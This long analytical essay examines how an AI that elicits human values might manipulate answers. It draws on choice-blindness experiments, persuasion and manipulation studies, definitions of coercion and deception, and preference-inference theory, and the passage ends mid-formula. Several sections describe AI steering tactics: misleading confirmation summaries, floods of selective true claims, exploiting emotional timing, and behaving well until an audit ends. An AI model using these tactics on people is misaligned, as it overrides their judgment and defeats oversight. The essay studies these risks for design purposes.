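People may not notice when a system attributes the wrong answer to them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Wu reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise explained, confidently and in detail, a choice they had never made. Johansson and Hall named this choice blindness.

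Hall and Johansson later applied the trick to morality, using a paper survey. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements. When they turned the page, a hidden patch of glue peeled off some of the statements and exposed others with the opposite meaning. For instance, a statement that governments should be forbidden from mass surveillance of e-mail became a statement that this should be permitted, while the participant's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to explain their answers. By Wu's account, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some of those who missed one argued for the position they had just rejected.

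Wu applied the method to the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty paid annotators each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Annotators objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One annotator had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer got the name "morning star" from the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information".

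The true share of swaps that went unnoticed is probably lower than 91%. A swap counted as detected only if the annotator's written justification said that the response shown was not the one they had chosen, so annotators who felt that something was off but didn't say so were counted as not noticing. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu's margin of error, 86% to 94%, also treats the 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four.

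More importantly, each swap came after the annotator had chosen, when a real platform would already have stored the correct label. The experiment therefore shows that a confirmation step is a weak safeguard, not that annotators produce wrong labels. An AI interviewer might sum up a long conversation as "so you would put family before career" and ask whether that is right. If the summary is wrong, many people may still agree and even give reasons for it. An AI with something to gain could exploit this by misstating the summary, without influencing the original answer.

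Wu ran a separate simulation to test the effect of mislabelled preferences, flipping a portion of the labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on the result. The size of the reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels, but its accuracy at picking the preferred response, the usual quality check, dropped by only 0.9 percentage points.

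The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the clearest winner left the signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% that were the closest calls almost destroyed it. Wu argues that choice blindness is worst for close calls, but the study's evidence for this comes from AI judges, not the human annotators. The simulation also flipped labels in both directions, whereas an AI steering towards an easy goal would push them all the same way, and those errors don't cancel out however many people it asks.

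Choice blindness in annotation concerns people's memory of an answer within a single task, and preferring one chatbot reply to another is very different from holding a moral conviction. The moral survey is closer to testing convictions, and people noticed the switches more often there. The trick may also change people's views. Wu cites experiments in which people who were tricked into defending a preference for a face carried that preference into later choices, and in which reversing people's answers on a political survey shifted how they said they would vote.

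### A conversation with a hidden goal

An AI in conversation can do far more than reorder questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, reports nine experimental studies using the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Participants stated a view on a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or said which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

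- *Cards.* The participant turned over six cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- *Goal only.* The participant chatted with the AI for at least five exchanges. The AI had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side, with instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- *Told to manipulate.* The AI had the same sort of hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

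Afterwards participants gave their view again and had the chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, give up part of their bonus to a campaign group or for a trial of the supplement, stake money on the investment plan, or ask to speak to an adviser. At the end, the researchers explained that the campaign groups and products were fictitious.

The clearest measure of steering is the share of people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards and ended on the side of the AI or the cards. The percentages below are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published participant counts. The figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards, where 1 means no difference.

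| Domain | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

The odds of switching are the number of people who switched for each person who did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In finance, 327 people switched and 175 did not after talking to the AI told to manipulate, which gives odds of 1.87. After the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

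An AI in the child's position could gain a lot from such a difference. Suppose it will adopt whichever fund the person ends up preferring as its goal, and one of the two goals is worth nine points more to it. By talking instead of showing cards, it gains an average of 9 × 0.30 = 2.7 points for each person who initially preferred the fund worth less to it.

People's actions moved less than their stated views. On policy, 40% of people signed a petition supporting the AI's side after talking to the AI told to manipulate, compared with 34% after the cards. Donations did not differ significantly. In finance, 62% staked money on their plan, compared with 52%. In health, the AI made no detectable difference to what people did.

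Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least in health, and that success in one domain does not predict success in another. But the ranking depends heavily on the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured side, the finance cards substantially strengthened the view of only 17%, while the health cards did so for 58%. The AI told to manipulate did so for 49% in finance and 59% in health. The health cards carried invented reviews from ordinary users, which may have been persuasive, and participants found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful. So the health result may partly mean that six one-sided reviews moved people about as well as an AI could, which would still show that the way of asking matters.

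The cards also limit what we can conclude about the total effect. They were one-sided, so the experiment compared two kinds of steering, with no neutral condition. Some of the 46% who changed their minds after reading the health cards might have done so without reading anything.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America on 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and the Americans differed from each other on 5 of 12. Indians were more likely to commit money or sign up for something in the health and policy studies, although their stated views strengthened less. These comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards. The policies also differed by country, and Indian participants were given a different set of funds. The comparisons therefore show that people responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but do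 not isolate a difference in how well the AI steered them. Even so, a designer who has tested a procedure in one country should not assume that the result holds in another.

All of this happened within one session, so the study measures only what people answered at the time. Most of the study concerns products that participants had never heard of, and its policy questions mix facts with values. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She adds that the company is still exploring how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more open to influence. Akbulut and colleagues define coercion separately from manipulation and did not test it. They also regard causing real harm in an experiment as indefensible,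 so a realistic test of threats is unlikely, and the part of a ban that covers coercion will have to rest on grounds other than measured effects.

### Manipulative tactics do not predict the effect

Akbulut and colleagues found that telling an AI to manipulate people did not consistently help it win them over. This matters for a ban on manipulative questioning, which assumes that manipulation is what moves people. In the policy studies, another language model searched every AI response for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and casting doubt on what the person sees or remembers. The AI used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they won over on policy or, in most respects, on finance, but the AI told to manipulate did better on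 health.

People were less likely to change their views when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the conversations cast doubt on other sources or maligned some group. No individual tactic was associated with a change in behaviour.

This does not prove that guilt and fear fail. The AI may have fallen back on them when someone was already resisting, which would make the tactics look useless even if they helped. The detector was also unreliable enough to hide real relationships. It agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set, where the humans themselves agreed poorly.

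Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different design in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK bring an everyday question to GPT-4o, such as whether to put more time into a career or how to cope with loneliness. They varied whether the model had a hidden aim, whether the aim was harmful or benign, and whether the model had the person's profile. Participants rated a related statement before and after the chat, for example that overworking can improve life outcomes. The researchers then ran four published methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models asked to predict the movement directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it.

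Some of these statements are closer to questions of value than a choice between funds is, because they concern what is worth giving one's time to. But participants again answered right after the chat, and they rated general statements about work rather than making decisions about their own lives.

The two studies are evidence against enforcing a ban only by looking for visible signs of manipulation. A polite model with a goal can move people about as far as one that plays on their guilt. Participants' own judgments were also unreliable. In the policy studies, they gave the AI with a hidden goal an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective, and 3.5 when it was instructed to manipulate. Defining manipulation and catching a model that has learned it in training are separate problems, but neither a list of tactics nor users' complaints can replace measuring how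 far a model moves people's answers.

### Information as a means of steering

The best evidence on what persuades people, if not guilt and fear, comes from a project, first released in June 2026, that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so this project did have a neutral condition.

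The AI systems moved people by about 13 points out of 100. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including several world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, been paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could study the AI that had outperformed them, they moved people by 9.7 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

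Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to the debaters' average message length of about 50 words, down from nearly 300, and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

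The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, and a correlation over 13 groups is only suggestive. Even so, the result is relevant to Shah's procedure, which starts with the AI informing the person about the options, because these systems had instructions to persuade people by supplying information. An AI could select thirty true claims that favour the option it finds easier and state them politely, without breaking any rule against lying, threatening or exploiting anyone's emotions. A cap on length and speed would be easy to check, but in this experiment it reduced the AI's effect by only 4.2 points, leaving more than half of it.

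It is uncertain whether giving people more information persuades them as well on questions of value. A person deciding about a tax can learn facts that bear on it, but facts can't settle whether she would still be herself after losing most of her memories. But the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4), and everybody knows little about a wholly new question. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers about national policy. People's views of their own lives may be harder to shift, or easier if the AI has talked to them for months.

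An AI that tailored its approach to each person could move answers further than these averages. Akbulut and colleagues describe the evidence on tailoring as conflicting. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another large study found only a small gain. Both studies concern persuasion, and nobody has published a comparable test in which an AI tailors the wording of questions about values.

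### Passing answers can still set a goal

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted all the participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their policy views again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a small part of the change lasted. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The researchers preregistered the main experiments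 but not this follow-up, which is still the best available measure of how long such effects last.

There is much less evidence on how long the effects of manipulative wording last. For *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) followed 120 people for a week and report that the effects of appeals to authority wore off slowly. However, they recruited through mailing lists and measured persistence with their own index, on which even neutral messages scored 0.32, compared with 0.61 for appeals to authority.

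Fading effects are good news for an election, because a voter persuaded in March may have returned to her old view by autumn. But if an AI records a person's values on the day it asks, a 13-point shift produced within 14 minutes goes into the record, and the AI keeps pursuing a goal that she no longer endorses once she returns to her earlier view. A designer who measures only lasting change would miss this problem.

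The designer can also use this fading to check an answer. If the answer came mainly from the conversation, it should weaken by the time someone else asks again later, so the AI could wait for a second answer before acting on a goal that matters. How long it should wait is unclear, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes right after the conversation and then not again for at least five months. They also did not test repeated conversations. An AI that talks to the same person every day could renew the effect before it fades, and the second answer would then match the first because of the AI's repeated influence.

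## Write down which ways of asking are allowed

The way an AI asks a question can change people's answers, so its designer has to decide which ways of asking to allow. She can write a standard, such as "do not manipulate or coerce", and have someone judge each question by it. Or she can list the permitted methods and forbid everything else. Traffic law uses both standards and precise rules. "Drive with due care" covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but drivers and courts can disagree about what it requires, whereas anyone with a radar gun can check whether a driver is speeding. The EU's AI Act uses a standard for manipulative systems.

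### Four ways to get a yes

Suppose an AI asks a woman whether she would accept the imperfect brain emulation that Armstrong imagined, and a yes would make the AI's later work easier.

The AI, which manages her medicines, could coerce her by threatening to stop ordering them unless she agrees. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of coercion from the philosopher Allen Wood, who says that coercion reduces a person's acceptable choices to one. Her judgment is sound, and the threat works because she correctly sees that she has only one acceptable option.

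In deception, the AI tries to make her believe something that it takes to be false, for instance that most people recover their lost memories within a year. It could do this without stating a falsehood, by describing accurately and at length the only three people who ever recovered theirs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent plane crashes to keep you from flying.

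An AI can manipulate someone without threatening her or giving her false beliefs. Suppose it has read her messages and knows that she fears death most in the days after a funeral, so it waits for a funeral before asking its question. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, and this case fits. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of that definition. Marcia Baron, for example, holds that someone can manipulate without knowing it, if they pursue an aim while being reckless about the means.

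The AI could also try rational persuasion. It tells her that it thinks she should accept, gives its reasons, and lets her argue back.

Carroll and colleagues separate these cases by whether the person knows about the influence and accepts it. Influence she knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents and coercion if she doesn't. If she doesn't know about it, it may be manipulation. Guilt is hard to classify this way. Suppose the AI tells her that her children will be heartbroken if she refuses, and she sees what it is doing, resents it and gives in. The influence is not covert, so it falls outside Susser's definition. She could still have refused with tolerable consequences, so it falls outside Wood's. Yet many people would call it manipulation, and the philosopher Robert Noggle lists pressure as one of three common accounts of the term, alongside trickery and bypassing reason. A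 designer who wants to forbid guilt-tripping should therefore name it explicitly.

Persuasion raises a different difficulty because most codes of conduct allow it, but an interviewer who persuades people is no longer finding out what they thought. A designer could therefore forbid the AI to influence answers at all. Some researchers propose counting every intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a system that teaches mathematics, since it exists to change what pupils believe. The objection is weaker for an interviewer, whose job is to learn what people think. It is strong again for morally underdefined questions, because any explanation of the offer influences the answer.

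### Whether an outsider could check the standard

If designers can't be sure of the AI's motives, someone other than the AI must be able to tell when it breaks the standard. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. An auditor can look for such an incentive with a causal influence diagram, a chart with nodes for the AI's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the reward. If a path leads from a decision through the person's answer to the reward, the AI has an incentive to control the answer. For the household robot whose owner chooses between tidying and cooking, the path runs from the robot's wording to her choice, then to the robot's goal, and then to its score. An outsider who knows the training set-up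 could check this. They would need to examine the training data as well as the objective, because a language model that learns to imitate human text can pick up manipulative habits that its designers didn't intend. Analysts can also disagree about which nodes to draw, and in 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models. Even if an AI has an incentive to steer people's answers, it may never have learned to do so.

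Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an influence if it can be understood as planning how that influence serves an objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner give a more exact definition. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and believed the action would serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. But a language model's beliefs and goals are not written down anywhere an auditor can read them.

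A behavioural test might avoid this problem. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. An auditor could reverse which answer benefits the AI and see whether its wording changes. If it describes emulation as a cure for death when it benefits from a yes, and as replacement by a stranger when it benefits from a no, the difference is unlikely to be accidental. The auditor would need to control the AI's rewards or its beliefs about them, and an AI that recognised the test could behave well until it ended.

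Disclosure, meaning whether the AI told the person that it had something to gain from a particular answer, is easier to check than covertness. People who are asked whether they noticed any attempt to influence them may be wrong, and the question itself invites a yes. In Google DeepMind's experiments, people gave an AI with a hidden goal good marks for balance. Measuring how well people understand the system instead is also a problem, because even its designers do not fully understand it.

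Harm is the hardest to check. On a definition by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to a question, the auditor has to know what she would have answered otherwise. If he compares her answer with her earlier view, he counts every change as harm, including changes that come from learning something. He could instead compare it with the view she would have reached without the AI, but then he has to decide whether that means a human interviewer, a printed form, or no question at all. The verdict can depend on the baseline, and choosing one is itself a judgment about what is good for her.

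The main reason for having the standard is to prevent harm, but harm is the hardest part of it to check, while incentives are the easiest. An auditor can check most of a closed list of allowed ways of asking with only a record of what the AI did.

### A closed list

A strict list for value elicitation might contain six rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
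| Fixed wording, written by people | Phrases chosen to produce a yes | The writers' own slant, and the choice of whom to ask and when | Nobody corrects misunderstandings |
| Random order | An order chosen to suit the AI's goal | Each person still hears one order, which may decide her answer | Some questions make sense only in sequence |
| Balanced information | A flood of true claims for one side | Disputes about which sides exist and what counts as equal | People must prepare material for each question, and weak arguments get equal space |
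| No personalisation | Use of a person's history, fears or habits | Wording that works on nearly everyone | Explanations that suit nobody in particular |
| No adaptive follow-up | Challenging only the answers that the AI dislikes | Misleading summaries of what the person said | Detail, and concerns that the writers did not foresee |
| Time to reflect | Answers given in the heat of the moment | Influence during the waiting period | Delay, which rules it out in an emergency |

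The list works only if it is closed, so it has to specify everything that can change an answer, including typeface, colour, tone of voice and time of day. The same sentence in an anxious voice is a different question. The AI must not choose the respondents either, or it could do what the child did by choosing which parent to ask. A lottery or a person would have to choose them.

Random order and time to reflect do less than they seem to. Random order stops the AI from choosing the order, but it does not remove the order's effect on each answer. The two orders balance out across a thousand respondents, but if a single person's answer depends on the order, chance now decides that answer. A forced delay did not shrink the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. A pause may help against pressure or a passing mood, but it cannot give a person a settled view if they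 have none.

### What adaptive questions are worth

Research on AI interviewers mostly concerns the rules on fixed wording and follow-up, which are also the rules that most limit an AI that is good at conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) argued early on for letting the AI choose its own questions. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they like to read, which e-mail addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. In six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure, it predicted better after asking its own questions than after reading people's written descriptions of their preferences. The study was too small to establish a difference on the moral question.

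A good follow-up question reminds people of cases they forgot in their written descriptions. One participant wrote that an e-mail address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed people's preferences. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after talking to GPT-4 with the share among people who had only written a description, and found no shift. This is mild reassurance at best, because each group had only 20 to 30 people and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. GPT-4 also had no incentive to steer people toward particular answers, so the test shows little about an AI that has one.

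A much newer study measured how much information is lost when questions are fixed. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American homeowners to answer questions about windows and doors, either from an AI interviewer that followed up on their answers (139 people) or from a fixed list on the same platform (154 people). People said more to the adaptive interviewer, 952 words on average against 609, and their interviews yielded 238 distinct customer needs against 188. In samples of 24 interviews, the AI uncovered about as many needs as professional human interviewers did (112 and 109), while the fixed questions uncovered only 76.

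The researchers then gave each interview to a language model, together with the person's demographic details and some questionnaire answers, and had the model predict how that person would rate advertisements and rank marketing claims. The extra material from the adaptive interviews made no real difference to accuracy on the ratings, which was 0.743 with the adaptive interviews and 0.742 with the fixed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that an AI that must predict what people want may lose little accuracy by using fixed wording. But the model already scored about 0.73 with demographic details alone, so the test could not show much benefit from any kind of interview. Deng and colleagues also did not test whether the follow-up questions had suggested some of the additional needs. And the interviews concerned preferences about windows, so the result may not apply to convictions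 about death or identity.

When an AI follows up by proposing an interpretation of someone's answer, the person may accept it even if it is wrong. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,800 Americans that used a chatbot built on GPT-3, which was already an old model. In one condition, people answered in their own words, and the bot assigned each answer to a category and asked whether that was right. People accepted between 92% and 96% of its suggestions, depending on the question, but independent human coders who judged a sample of the same answers agreed with the bot between 61% and 91% of the time. When the question was why people held their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of the bot's suggestions, while the coders agreed with it 67% of the time.

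Some of that gap may come from the coders' mistakes, since respondents know best what they meant. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it fitted 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. The annotators who defended choices they had never made showed a similar tendency. A list that bans adaptive questions but lets the AI ask "so you mean X, is that right?" would still leave it an effective way to steer people's answers.

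In another condition the bot asked for more detail, at most once per question. People gave more specific answers and more reasons, though measures of their vocabulary showed little sign of new ideas. The average chat took six minutes instead of three, and people rated the experience slightly worse. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of respondents said a conversation with an AI captured their views much better than a standard survey, yet many would rather have the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers instead of speaking.

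Fixed wording doesn't guarantee that everyone answers the same question. In 1997 work cited by Barari and colleagues, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad found that people misunderstood survey questions less when they could clarify the questions with the interviewer.

A designer might keep some of the benefit of free questioning by using two rounds. In the first, the AI would ask freely, but the answers would not set its goals. People would then read those answers and write fixed questions for the second round, and only the answers to these would count. The designer could also allow a scripted follow-up, such as "can you say more?", provided that the AI uses it after every answer. An AI that used it only after a "no" would be pressuring people without using any forbidden words. The AI could still influence which concerns reach the people writing the questions, and none of these studies tested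 such an arrangement.

### Whether the line presupposes human values

The people who write a closed list supply the knowledge of what is fair to ask. But they have to foresee the questions, and Armstrong's hardest cases are ones nobody has foreseen. A standard could cover those cases, but then the AI itself must recognise manipulation. Armstrong doubts that it could do so without already knowing a great deal about human values.

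Armstrong's *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* gives the example of an AI that makes an explanatory video to persuade someone to take a reasonable course of action. The video and its result look ordinary, but the colours hypnotise that particular viewer. The AI predicted this effect and chose that colour scheme over other ordinary-looking ones because of it. An observer who sorted the AI's actions into good, bad and weird would find nothing to object to. Armstrong considers forcing the AI to rely on human-level models of the world, but calls that a different and much harder problem.

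Knowing when to ask raises the same difficulty. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is between the robot and the wall. Armstrong also considers a rule that the AI should go up to the meta-level, asking people how it should consult them, whenever it could get people to give any answer. An AI that always had this power would have to do this for every six-centimetre move. To apply the rule sensibly, it has to know what people care about.

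Shah answered by analogy that a woman named Alice could meet these demands when helping Bob, even though she doesn't know what he would want after ideal reflection. He thought she could even help an alien. She would make mistakes, but probably no catastrophic ones unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that saying a certain word was the worst thing that could happen. Armstrong replied that Alice could not help a sufficiently alien alien, because she would read human assumptions into everything it said and did. Shah thought she should first learn how the alien's mind works and be very cautious until she had. He saw no reason an intelligent Alice couldn't learn this.

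Byrnes objected that Armstrong had criticised a different proposal from his. He agreed that if people grade an AI's actions and train it to earn good grades, it may learn only to look acceptable. He wanted the AI to learn the concept of helpful, norm-following conduct, perhaps from watching videos of people, and then to act only on plans that fit the concept. The check would apply to the whole plan as the AI understands it. The hypnotic video would fail this check because the AI knows why it picked the colours, even if nobody else can tell.

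Byrnes also argued that more intricate norms would require more videos, but that aiming the AI's motives at the concept would take no more effort. If no plan fitted, the AI would do nothing and leave the decision to people. Armstrong thought that an AI able to judge which trade-offs are acceptable in making a cup of tea would already have nearly all of human preferences. Another participant warned that an optimiser searching for plans that meet written criteria will find some that violate an unwritten one.

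Byrnes's argument is persuasive for clear cases. A language model that has read about threats and hypnosis can recognise both. But a search for effective questions tends to lead to borderline cases, where people also disagree about what counts as coercion or manipulation. When Google DeepMind's researchers tested an automated detector of manipulative tactics on hard examples, the human raters agreed poorly with one another, so learning the concept better would not settle those cases.

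Armstrong accepts that an AI need not know all human values, as long as it has enough "structural assumptions" to work out the rest when required. He thinks Shah believes that a well-defined system of human feedback could serve as one of these assumptions. Armstrong thinks some such assumptions are unavoidable because of a mathematical result.

### Why behaviour cannot separate a preference from an error

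Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could learn about someone's values by watching what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which stands for all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes included. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

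$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can learn at most the agent's policy, $\pi$. The first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

Say the woman accepts emulation when the AI calls it a cure for death, and refuses when it calls it replacement by someone who has read her diary. All of these accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

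- She wants nothing, and her answers are reflexes.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she chose each time.
- She is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of whatever she chooses.

Watching her for longer would not help, because each account can predict everything she will ever do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. These accounts are not interchangeable for an AI that acts on a person's behalf, because they imply opposite actions.

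Scientists usually escape such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program that predicts the woman's behaviour, each absurd account takes only a little more code, such as "score 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else". A sensible account takes more, because it must also specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs therefore favours the absurd accounts. It cannot even distinguish her values from their exact reverse, since changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes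 almost no code.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that every sensible account is long, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

### What this means for a manipulated answer

An appendix to the paper applies the result to manipulation. It considers a person in two situations. In the first she is left alone, and in the second an AI overrides her behaviour so that she acts as if she had a new goal. Three of the explanations it considers fit her behaviour. She may be rational in both situations but really want different things in the second. The AI may have disabled her judgment but happened to push her towards what she wants in the second situation. Or her wishes may be unchanged and the AI forced her behaviour. Her behaviour rules out only the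 explanation that she is rational in both situations and her wishes never changed, because she would then have acted the same way in both.

Comparing wordings has the same limit. An experiment can show that the wording changed her answer, but it cannot show which answer was hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI as overriding a person's wishes if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. Regret is the gap between the best result she could have had by her own reward function and the result she got, so applying the definition requires already knowing that function. Under this definition, an AI also overrides her wishes if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational. They acknowledge that the definition does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

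The uncertainty can even give the AI a reason to steer. Suppose that leaving the woman alone scores 10 by the wishes she probably has. Steering her scores 9 by those wishes, but 200 by a twisted set of wishes that the AI thinks has a 1% chance of being the true one. Steering is then worth

$$0.99 \times 9 + 0.01 \times 200 = 10.91$$

on average, so the AI steers her although it is 99% sure that this makes things worse for her.

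### How far ordinary assumptions help

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable and which wishes are likely.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. The call alone doesn't show which explanation is true. Reading the procedure in her head could show it, if the parts of that procedure mean what they seem to mean. Watching her in other games would normally show it too, but only because we already assume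 a lot about people.

A designer can write some of these assumptions down. An answer given under threat is weaker evidence of what a person wants than the same answer given freely. A rested, well-informed person makes fewer mistakes about what she wants. If an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the screen reverses her answer, at least one of her answers does not reflect a settled view. Few people would dispute any of these assumptions, and together they are enough to reject the three absurd accounts and recognise ordinary coercion.

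Language models offer a richer source of information about human values, since they learn from text in which people constantly explain and criticise each other's choices. Shah remarked in 2021 that GPT-3 might already know more about human values than he did. But writing is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and someone has to assume that people's comments about their own and others' mistakes are broadly reliable. That assumption can be stated briefly, which supports Shah and Byrnes. The theorem shows that an AI needs some assumptions, but it doesn't show that the AI needs a nearly complete account of human values.

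The assumption is weakest where the designer most needs it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and between individuals, and that changing the order of questions can alter how people assess their own values. So if someone asks the woman afterwards whether the AI manipulated her, her answer will also depend on how they ask. And if emulation is a morally underdefined question for her, neither yes nor no has to be a mistake, so the AI could not determine which answer to act on even with a perfect account of human error.

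## Remove the AI's reason to steer the answers

A list of permitted questions is hardest to enforce when the AI gains by breaking it, so removing the gain from steering answers leaves less to police. The household robot has a reason to talk its owner into choosing cooking because her choice sets its goal and cooking would earn it a higher score. A designer can remove that reason by taking the goal from an answer the robot can't influence by what it says, or by leaving changes in the owner's mind out of the robot's score. The designer can also change how the robot learns from ratings or how far ahead it plans.

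### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual learning with an envelope. Suppose people tell a new AI to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. Nothing the AI does can change that text, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If they instead tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own and put it in.

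The third version of the instruction is to maximise the reward function that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still get hold of the envelope and forge its contents, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the forgery is no evidence of what people would have written without the AI.

To put this in symbols, the designer picks a default policy, $\pi$, which is a fixed plan that the AI might have followed, such as staying switched off or reading out a question that people wrote. In each environment $\mu$, the default policy would lead to various complete histories $h_n$ with certain probabilities. The original learning process, $\rho$, turns each history into probabilities over reward functions $R$. Averaging over the histories gives a new rule, $\eta_\pi$:

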